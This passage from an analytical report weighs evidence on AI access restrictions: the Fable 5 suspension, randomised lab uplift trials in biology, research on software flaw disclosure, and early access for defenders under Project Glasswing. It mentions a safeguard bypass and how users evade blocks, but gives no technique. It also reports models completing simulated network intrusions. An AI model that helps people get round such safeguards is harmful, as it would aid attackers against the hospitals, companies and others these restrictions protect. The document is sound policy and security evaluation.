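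Merging is also a weak measure of quality. Hua found that in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, usually within half an hour, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied. If Fable 5 saved people time or produced code with fewer hidden faults, the merge rate might not reflect it.

Developers had used the model for only three days before it disappeared. They had little time to learn what it did well, and they may have tried it on unusual work. Hua's other figures imply that β₁ is about 0.7 points and β₃ about 2.2. If Fable 5 caused the gain, the larger coefficient should belong to the first phase, when the model appeared in three times as large a share of the pull requests. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but the pattern is not evidence that the model had an effect.

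Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic had also released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June. Any of these could have reduced developers' use of Fable 5, so the 26.9% share does not measure how many preferred it. The share also understates the recovery, because a third of the group's pull requests in July had a Claude line without a model name, and most of those came from one developer. Fable 5 accounted for about 41% of the pull requests with a model name.

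Hua saw only a small part of these developers' work. During the suspension, 84 of them opened a pull request with a Claude line, and such pull requests made up about 7% of the group's total. An analysis of all their pull requests gave a smaller gain of 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). One of many alternative calculations, which counted every developer equally, found a significant gain of 3.6 points, but its interval began at 0.1. The placebo estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). This is only partly reassuring, because the range includes false effects larger than the main result.

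### Evasion and substitution

People who lose access to a model can evade the restriction or switch to another model. Evasion was possible in Italy because OpenAI blocked users by location. It was almost impossible with Fable 5 because Anthropic had shut the model down for everyone, but users could easily change models. During the suspension, 74.6% of the affected group's pull requests named Opus 4.8, which had scored 69% on a standard programming test, compared with 80% for Fable 5. Italian programmers also kept access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google did not launch it in Europe until July.

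Both responses affect what a study can claim. The Italian studies estimate the effect of announcing a ban that people could partly evade, which is smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT. Hua could correct for partial use because the pull requests named the model, but Kreitmeir and Raschky could not, because searches for VPNs do not show who went back to ChatGPT. Hua estimates the loss from switching to a slightly weaker model, which may be far smaller than the loss from having no model.

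Substitution can also affect the comparison group. The developers who lost Fable 5 moved to Opus 4.8, the model that Hua's comparison group was using. If the extra demand slowed Opus 4.8, it hurt both groups, and the daily constants remove this effect only if it was equal for both. In a study of misuse, attackers who moved to another model would inflate the estimate, as the displaced fraudsters did in the voice-cloning example.

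How much a restriction improves safety depends partly on how many attackers evade it or switch to another model. Suppose that 100 people want to use a model for attacks when the government blocks it. If 40 get round the block, 45 switch to another model and 15 give up, the block has prevented 15 attacks. Productivity studies of programmers cannot supply these numbers, because attackers differ from programmers. Attackers have more reason to evade a block. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so honest employees may lose access first. But attackers may also have harder problems than the routine work in Hua's data, and a weaker model might work badly for them.

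### What a test of the security rationale would have needed

Nobody appears to have published a study of misuse during the Fable 5 suspension. The order could have improved security directly only if hostile users could exploit the bypass, could not do the same with other models, and lost that ability when Fable 5 went offline. Checking each of these conditions would require separate records.

| Assumption | Record needed | Who could have kept it |
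|---|---|---|
| Hostile users exploited the bypass | Prompts from 9 to 12 June that match the technique, and the accounts that sent them | Anthropic |
| Other models were worse for the purpose | Success rates of Fable 5 and its rivals on the same new software flaws | Government testers |
| Hostile users did not simply switch | Later activity of the suspicious accounts on other models | Anthropic and its competitors |
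| Fewer attacks succeeded | Dated intrusions, with evidence of which model the attackers used | Cybersecurity agencies and victims |

Preserving the prompts was most urgent because, under Fable 5's 30-day retention rule, unflagged prompts from 9 June could be deleted as early as 9 July. When the government issued the order, it therefore needed to ask for them to be kept. Anthropic describes the retention rule as a change of policy for Fable 5, and comparable records may not exist for every customer of its other models.

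Anthropic's own tests bear on the second assumption and suggest that the marginal risk was low. But the company wanted the order lifted, and it describes the flaws it first reviewed as minor and already known. A convincing test would use flaws absent from every model's training data and record how many attempts each model needed. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed scoring a bypass by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it requires and how easily others can find it. Independent testers could have produced those scores within days and published them with the order.

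Anthropic could not block foreign nationals alone, so the suspension blocked everyone and removed the best comparison. If American users had kept access, investigators could have compared changes in suspicious activity between them and foreign nationals. Instead, they would have had to rely on the number of attacks over time, and 19 days is too short for that. If they normally confirmed 100 AI-assisted intrusions in 19 days, chance alone would move the count between about 80 and 120, so they could not have detected the effect of a suspension that prevented 10.

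The order may also have helped by pushing Anthropic to build the new classifier. That is easier to test, because testers can run the same attacks against the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that government testers examined both and judged them extraordinarily strong, but the 99% figure applies to only one technique. Testers would need to try reworded versions of that technique and count how many ordinary debugging requests each classifier blocks. The result would show whether the order made Fable 5 harder to misuse, but not whether anyone had been misusing it.

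## Randomised trials of AI help in a biology laboratory

In the two withdrawals, economists had to find a comparison group afterwards. An experimenter can create one by randomly choosing who gets a model. The two groups are then alike on average in skill, motivation and every other trait, measured or not, so any difference in their results comes from the model or from chance. This difference estimates the model's uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it.

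A trial of this kind can show whether a model makes people more capable, but not whether anyone would use the capability to hurt others. The participants are volunteers doing harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, because no ethics board would let researchers give a model to a random half of a group of would-be attackers and measure the harm.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

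The language-model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was completing the three core tasks.

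Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The design protected this comparison well. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the experiment, but before they learned who had been in which group. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, which kept the random groups intact. Four people in the internet-only group admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

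The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the study's funding and had a representative on the advisory board. Staff at several developers helped design the study. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

### The smallest effect the trial could detect

The researchers expected about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the language-model group to finish, and chose a sample size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large proportional improvement.

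The smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, a customary standard, is approximately

p₂ − p₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ is the true success rate without a model, p₂ is the rate with one, and n is the number of people in each group. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the difference. The trial used a one-sided test at the 5% level, in which a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The extra 0.842 gives an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold.

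With p₁ at 6.6% and n at 76, the equation gives a p₂ of about 20%. Hong and colleagues used a test that is stricter when successes are few, which raises p₂ to about 21%. The trial could therefore have reliably detected an effect only if the models had more than tripled the success rate. The next table applies the same test to smaller effects.

| True success rate with a model | Compared with 6.6% | Chance that the trial finds a significant gain |
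|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 1.4 times | 9% |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 29% |
| 20% | 3 times | 74% |
| 22% | 3.3 times | 83% |

If the models had doubled novices' chances of success, the trial would have had about a 30% chance of detecting the effect. With five successes in the internet-only group, the language-model group needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues' own calculation is somewhat more favourable, but still gives only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

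The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out uplift, though the trial is better evidence against very large effects. In a survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast success rates of 12% without a model and 27% with one. If the true rate with a model had been 27%, the trial would almost certainly have detected the difference. But a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, and about 1,200 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase.

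Detecting an effect on an easier task takes fewer people. In the internet-only group, 55.3% succeeded at growing cells, one of the three core tasks, so the trial could have detected a rise to about 75%, or 1.4 times that rate. The language-model group reached 68.8%, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider (79.7% with a model against 62.5% without) and significant. That comparison is less reliable, because having a model may have affected who kept attending, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

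### What the post-hoc estimate adds

Because few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%.

The main outcome counts someone who completed two core tasks as a failure, but the combined estimate counts both successes. Another analysis of partial progress also favoured the language-model group, a larger share of which reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps. If an official had to guess the uplift from mid-2025 models, a modest gain would be a better guess than none.

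The combined estimate of 1.42 is still weaker evidence than the main outcome. The researchers decided on the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and chose one of several statistical models by how well it predicted the data. The other models gave similar combined estimates, which is somewhat reassuring. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the tasks have something in common, so results from the easy ones influence the estimate for the hard ones. If language models help people grow cells but not do the harder work, 1.42 is too high for the hard tasks.

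Participants also chose what to work on, and could attempt one core task only after succeeding at another. So the combined estimate cannot fully separate a model's help on a task from differences in who attempted it and how much time they had left. The estimate also applies to a single task, whereas an attacker would have to complete the whole chain of tasks.

### Would the result hold outside the trial?

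The participants were novices, and people with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI help on the cell-growing task, but almost everyone in the trial had very little experience. A trained person might also succeed without a model, in which case restricting models would prevent less. Testing these possibilities would require a separate trial with trained participants.

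The models are also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reanalysed the participants' conversations with them in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, two organisations that study biological risks from AI. For one core task, Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the language-model group requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which seemed to show that the manual work was the difficulty. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people used a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

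The models often gave wrong advice at the planning stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and conclude that later trials could find more uplift. The 41% may be too high for the whole group, since the people who planned correctly may also have done the lab work more carefully. But the finding weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill will keep novices from succeeding however good the models become.

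No published trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in a physical laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data, but it tests the models alone, so the scores do not measure how much a novice could do with a model's help.

The conditions of the trial could bias the estimate in either direction:

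- **Motivation.** Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. A determined attacker might persist for longer. About 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although a photograph may help it to find what went wrong.
- **Time.** The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, and participants could not study the tasks outside them. Some might have finished with another two months. Extra time could also help people without a model catch up.
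- **Materials.** Active Site supplied the laboratory and everything in it. An attacker would have to obtain these, so the success rates say little about how many attacks would succeed. A model might also help with finding supplies, which the trial did not test.
- **Safeguards.** With the classifiers off, the trial measured what the models could do without that protection. If an ordinary user's service blocks some of the same questions, the uplift for that user should be smaller.

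New models also come out faster than researchers can test them in trials. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, one of the researchers who ran the trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it was running. The researcher recommends running about two such trials a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each new model predict what people can do with it.

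### Other uplift studies

Studies done on a computer are cheaper than laboratory trials, and one found much larger gains. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Scale AI (which supplies data and tests to AI developers), SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley gave novices up to 13 hours to answer biology problems, with or without language models. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

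*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Amazon ran on one of its own models before release, in collaboration with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm. People with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

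| Study | Who ran it | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Active Site, partly funded by an AI industry body | Laboratory work by novices | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers | Novices' answers to problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
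| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Expert grades for written attack plans | Material uplift confirmed for radiological plans only |

These results are compatible, because a novice can copy a model's correct answer straight into a computer test, but in the laboratory they must also carry out the procedure. All three outcomes are proxies for the ability to cause harm. Completed laboratory work is the closest proxy, though it covers only part of what an attack would require.

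Amazon's design also shows how hard it is to isolate a model's effect, even with a control group. Some participants planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues call the improvement revisionist uplift, but it could also come from another day of thinking, because the group that never used the model did not return for the second day. They avoid this problem when they compare people who used the model from the start with people who planned without it.

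Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by RAND, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without models from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference between the groups, but with so few teams it could hardly have detected a moderate one.

### From uplift to a case for restricting access

Uplift is only one of the quantities needed to justify an access restriction. The harm that a restriction prevents is roughly

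N × s × (pₘ − pₐ) × h

N is the number of people who would try to use the model for an attack, and s is the share whom the restriction stops from using it. Their chance of gaining the dangerous capability is pₘ with the model and pₐ with the best alternative left to them. The average harm per person who gains it is h, which is small if most of them fail at a later stage. The Active Site trial helps to estimate pₘ but not the marginal risk, because its comparison group had only the internet and no downloadable model.

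A forecast gives a rough idea of how uplift might translate into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The risk would double, for example, if people like the trial's participants accounted for a quarter of it and their contribution rose fivefold while the rest stayed the same (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

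On the same assumption, the trial's estimate of 1.42, rounded to 1.4, would raise the total risk by about 10% (0.75 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 1.1). If a restriction kept half of these people away from the model, but a downloadable model gave that half an uplift of 1.3 instead, the total would fall from 1.1 to about 1.09, a reduction of around 1%.

These numbers only illustrate the reasoning. The forecasters may have thought that a fivefold uplift for novices would also mean more help for experts, and the last two figures are invented. Even a 1% reduction could be worthwhile if an outbreak would kill millions of people and the restriction did little to hinder researchers. But outbreak records could never confirm an effect that small, so the case for the restriction would need separate evidence for each part of the calculation.

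Some of that evidence is obtainable. Developers can count the accounts that seek help with weapons, although this misses people whom the safeguards deterred from asking. Testers can measure how often users get round a block. A larger trial could supply the missing comparisons by assigning people at random to four conditions:

1. the internet only
2. the internet and the best downloadable model
3. the restricted model with its safeguards on
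4. the restricted model with its safeguards off

The gap between the third and fourth conditions would show how much capability the safeguards remove. The gap between the second and fourth would show how much the restricted model adds to what people can already download. The organisers would have to make sure the safeguards treat the harmless tasks like the dangerous ones they represent, or the safeguards would never block them. They would also need far more people. Dividing 153 participants among four groups would leave about 38 in each, and the trial would then usually fail to detect even a rise from 6.6% to 21%.

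## Early access for defenders against software attacks

Software attacks happen every day, so researchers can count them and test whether giving defenders information or tools before everyone else reduces attacks. This is more direct than laboratory trials, which measure what people could do with a model because biological attacks are too rare to count.

The oldest evidence concerns flaws in ordinary software. Someone who finds a security flaw can publish it immediately, which is called full disclosure. Under limited disclosure, they first tell only the vendor (the company or group that maintains the software) and publish later, to give the vendor time to write a patch, a correction that users install. Full disclosure warns users sooner, but it also tells attackers about the flaw.

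When a model is good at finding software flaws, restricting its release follows the same logic as limited disclosure. Vetted defenders get the model first and use the delay to fix their software.

### Does publication speed up the fix?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Their data came from the SecurityFocus database and CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and warns the public.

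The main confounder is severity. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and the people who find severe flaws may be more or less likely to publish them at once. If they are more likely to, the estimated effect of publicity on patching speed will be too high, because vendors would have hurried to fix those flaws anyway. If they are less likely to, the estimate will be too low. The researchers had a severity rating, but it captures only part of what makes a flaw urgent.

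The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, also concludes that disclosure accelerates patching. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the researchers' data stayed unpatched and presented the curve as a challenge to the belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The curve does not adjust for severity or type of vendor, so it does not refute the estimate, but the effect should be treated as dependent on those adjustments.

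If publicity speeds up fixes, private notice has the drawback of removing pressure on the vendor. A publication deadline can restore some of it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu modelled the "protected period" a vendor gets before publication. They concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that a shorter period can push vendors to deliver patches sooner.

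### Does publication increase attacks?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are computers that nobody uses for legitimate work, so almost any traffic reaching them is suspect. They recorded all traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, then checked it for attempts to exploit 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. They found attempts to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

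The researchers used flaws not yet published as the comparison group. They calculated how attacks on published, unpatched flaws changed from one period to the next and subtracted the change for the unpublished flaws. They estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day (standard error 0.33) and that patching a published flaw removed 0.48.

These figures appear to contain an arithmetical error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. The table compares the original estimates with a recalculation from the study's averages, and with a regression that controls for differences between flaws that don't change over time, such as severity.

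| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw (attacks per computer per day) | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average changes, as reported | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Average changes, recalculated | about +0.27 | about 0 |
| Regression with a constant for each flaw | +0.11 | +0.17 |

Even the recalculated 0.27 depends on a single week. Attacks on secret flaws averaged 2.38 a day in the first period, with a standard error almost as large, and 0.11 a day in the second. This drop in the comparison group accounts for the whole estimate. The regression result of 0.11 is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so it could also be due to chance.

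Patching appears to increase attacks under some of the study's methods and reduce them under others. The apparent increase may arise because vendors hurry out patches when attacks begin. When the researchers also allowed attacks to rise or fall with time, their model implied that patching prevented about 31 attacks a day, although published flaws had attracted an average of only 0.45 a day. The study is therefore weak evidence on how much publication or patching changes the number of attacks.

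Another finding by Arora and colleagues is more relevant to early access. When a vendor released a patch together with the announcement, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when no patch existed. They suggest that attackers learn about the flaw from the patch. Severity could again explain part of the gap, since vendors may have patches ready for the flaws that attackers want most. But if Arora and colleagues are right, releasing a patch protects the users who install it and puts the others at greater risk.

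The study also counted attempts without recording whether they would have succeeded on a real computer, and honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

### Full against limited disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed first to vendors. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious traffic, at 960 firms, and matches them to the US National Vulnerability Database. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar review of the paper.

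After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms than after limited disclosure, and a first attack was more likely on any given day. The effect was stronger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers exploit busy defenders. The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers add that attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. They infer that users protected themselves earlier and attackers moved on, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

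*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier analysis by Ransbotham and Mitra of the same number of firms, found that total attacks fell slightly after immediate disclosure. The finding that attacks start sooner is more stable than the findings on total attacks.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, people may publish a flaw immediately because it is serious or because the vendor ignored them, and attackers may prefer the same flaws. The database records each flaw's technical features but not how much attackers want to exploit it. Second, intrusion detection systems often recognise an attack only after someone has written a rule for it. Publication lets security companies write that rule sooner, so some attacks that appear to have started earlier may only have been detected earlier.

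Equal totals don't imply equal harm, because an attack succeeds only against someone who has not installed the patch. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on computers that had the flaw, and users have patched 30% of these computers in the first month and 70% in the second.

| | Attempts in month 1 | Attempts in month 2 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 800 | 200 | 620 |
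| Limited disclosure, same patching speed | 200 | 800 | 380 |
| Limited disclosure, only 10% and then 40% patched | 200 | 800 | 660 |

Delaying attacks helps only if defenders use the extra time. In the last row, slower patching cancels the whole benefit. Neither attack study measured how many users had patched, so neither can show which row is closest to reality.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and made it available only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software that began with about 50 organisations. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's maintainers. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic wanted defenders to find and patch flaws before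 criminals could use the next generation of models to attack banks, hospitals and power systems.

Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that it was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic also scanned thousands of open-source projects. According to its tally, cited by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by late May, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws (6%).

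Mozilla did much better with its own code, fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150, released in April. VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a two-week project. The 12-to-1 ratio does not measure Mythos Preview's advantage, because the effort may have differed and Mozilla had gained experience with such tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models" for the fixes.

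The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had not seen any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The benefit was therefore finding flaws faster and in greater numbers. Mozilla also employs engineers to check reports and write patches, while many open-source projects lack paid staff for this work.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

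The number of flaws found mostly reflects how hard people looked. Krikorian notes that most of the disclosed flaws have not been turned into working attacks. The count can also include flaws in code that few people run.

A count of fixed flaws is a closer measure of safety, but it depends on when the count is taken. Anthropic describes the industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. At the end of May, no flaw found after the April launch had reached 90 days, so many of the 1,499 unpatched flaws may have been recent. Suppose Anthropic had reported 800 of the flaws 50 days before the count and 796 only five days before, and maintainers had fixed 90 of the older ones and 7 of the newer ones. The overall rate would still be 6%, but the rate for flaws reported 50 days earlier would be 11%. Reports of time to fix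 should therefore track each flaw from the date it was reported, and count an unpatched flaw as not yet fixed, rather than as a failure.

Patching a flaw may not prevent an attack, because users may not install the patch and attackers might never have found the flaw. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Without AI, it might have stayed hidden for another 27 years, and in that case the patch prevented nothing. But the patch may have prevented a great deal of harm if attackers were about to get a model that could find the flaw.

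Of the three counts, the number of exploited flaws is closest to the safety outcome, which is the damage that successful attacks cause. It is also the hardest to measure, because victims may not notice an attack or know which flaw the attacker used.

### How long the head start lasted

A head start runs from the day defenders get a capability to the day attackers can get an equivalent one. Its length depends on the test of equivalence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models".

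Mythos Preview's advantage was in long tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of beginner-level security exercises, about the same as GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Krikorian reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10.

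The table counts days from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Test of equivalence | Comparable model | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Short security exercises | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 | None |
| Simulated network attack | GPT-5.5, in AISI's published results by 13 May | At most 36 days |
| Public model from Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, released with safeguards on 9 June | 63 days |
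| Downloadable model | Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, mid-June | About 70 days, if they are comparable |

The dates are more certain than the comparisons between models. With 10 attempts per model, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. These results are consistent with the two models being equally capable or with either being much better. Krikorian says the Chinese releases in the last row do not prove parity with Mythos. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the score is only an indirect measure of the ability to attack a real company.

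If safeguards stop attackers from using a public model's full abilities, the real head start could be longer than the table suggests. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's report that a newer version of the restricted model completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. If Anthropic gave the partners that version, their lead grew again in May.

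Another approach is to convert a gap in ability into time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. A model that handles tasks 1.5 times as long as its best rival's would be about 2.7 months ahead at the faster rate (4.7 × log₂ 1.5) and 4.7 months ahead at the slower one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, so the same gap may now last less time.

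On most of these measures, the head start was shorter than the 90 days the industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw. If a partner found a flaw on day 30 of a 63-day head start, 33 days remained for maintainers to write a patch and users to install it. Defenders could not have closed most of the flaws they found before comparable models appeared, unless they dealt with the dangerous ones much faster than the rest.

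### Does restriction hurt defenders more than attackers?

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that restriction makes people less safe. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check software with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so they gain less from a better model. They can also run downloadable models without being monitored. Saxe would release the best models widely, monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse.

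Krikorian made a similar case after the export control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. He wrote that such a control "can buy friction and time", but that friction is not safety. His argument is stronger against the order than against Glasswing, because the order took the tool away from defenders, including Mozilla, while Glasswing gave it to some defenders early. Glasswing disadvantages those outside it, such as a small software company that must wait while a large competitor repairs its products.

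The argument for early access is that defenders need time. A patch takes weeks to write and reach users, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. If everyone had received Mythos Preview on 7 April, attackers could have started searching open-source code for flaws on the same day as its maintainers.

The tally of 97 patches partly supports both sides. It shows that maintainers need time, as supporters of a delay say. It also suggests that they had too few people to check reports and write patches, as Krikorian argues. A longer restriction does not supply those people, and giving more defenders access might make matters worse for understaffed projects by sending them more reports than they can handle. Paying maintainers may help more than either a longer restriction or wider access.

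Saxe also points out that AI has so far mostly helped attackers with familiar tactics and caused no sudden crisis. That is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but developers had restricted the strongest model for most of the three months before he wrote, so both sides would expect no crisis.

### An evaluation that could settle it

The tallies from Anthropic and Mozilla have no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without early access. Anthropic could have created a comparison group, because it cannot scan thousands of open-source projects at once and some have to wait. It could pair projects with similar numbers of users, past flaws and paid staff, then randomly choose one from each pair to scan first and scan the other six months later. The delay would not require anyone to conceal a known flaw, because nobody would have looked for flaws in the second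 group's code yet.

The evaluator would record the same outcomes for covered projects (scanned early) and uncovered ones:

- **Time to fix.** This means days from report to patch, for flaws that other people report as well as those from the scan. If maintainers of covered projects take longer over ordinary reports, the scan is overloading them.
- **Installation.** The share of users running the corrected version 30 days after a patch shows how many people it protects.
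- **Time to first attack.** The clock should start on the day of random assignment and stop when someone exploits any previously unknown flaw in the project, including one the scan missed.

Counting attacks per known flaw would make the programme look more effective than it is, because scans add to the number of known flaws. Suppose a scan finds 50 flaws in a covered project, people find 5 in an uncovered project without a scan, and attackers exploit one flaw in each. The rates are 2% and 20%, even though each project suffered one attack. The evaluator should also run honeypots with software from both groups, so that attacks on either are equally likely to be detected. Break-ins with stolen passwords should serve as a placebo test, because fixing code should not change them.

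The timing of any gap between attacks on covered and uncovered projects would help distinguish the competing views. If the restriction works as intended, attackers lack a comparable tool during the head start, so both groups should suffer similar attacks until comparable models become public, after which uncovered projects should suffer more. If attackers already had equivalent tools, the gap should open as soon as covered projects install their patches. If attackers gain little from such models, as Saxe suspects, the gap should stay small throughout. Attackers moving from covered to uncovered software could also widen the gap, like the displaced fraudsters in the voice-cloning example.

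Partner organisations are harder to evaluate because Anthropic chose them. Comparing the first 50 with the 150 that joined in June would reduce selection bias, since both groups qualified. But the first group probably included the most important and best-staffed companies, and the comparison would cover only the period of about two months before the later group got access.

It is feasible to test whether some form of support helps maintainers fix flaws faster. If maintainers normally patch 50% of flaws within 90 days and the support raised this to 65%, a trial with about 170 flaws in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because flaws in the same project share the same maintainers. Testing whether early scanning reduces attacks would take a far larger study. If 1% of projects without early scanning were attacked through an unknown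 flaw in a year, and scanning halved that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 projects in each group. Anthropic would have to plan such a trial before scanning, and probably pool its results with those of other developers that give defenders early access.

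## Open model weights and the licences attached to them

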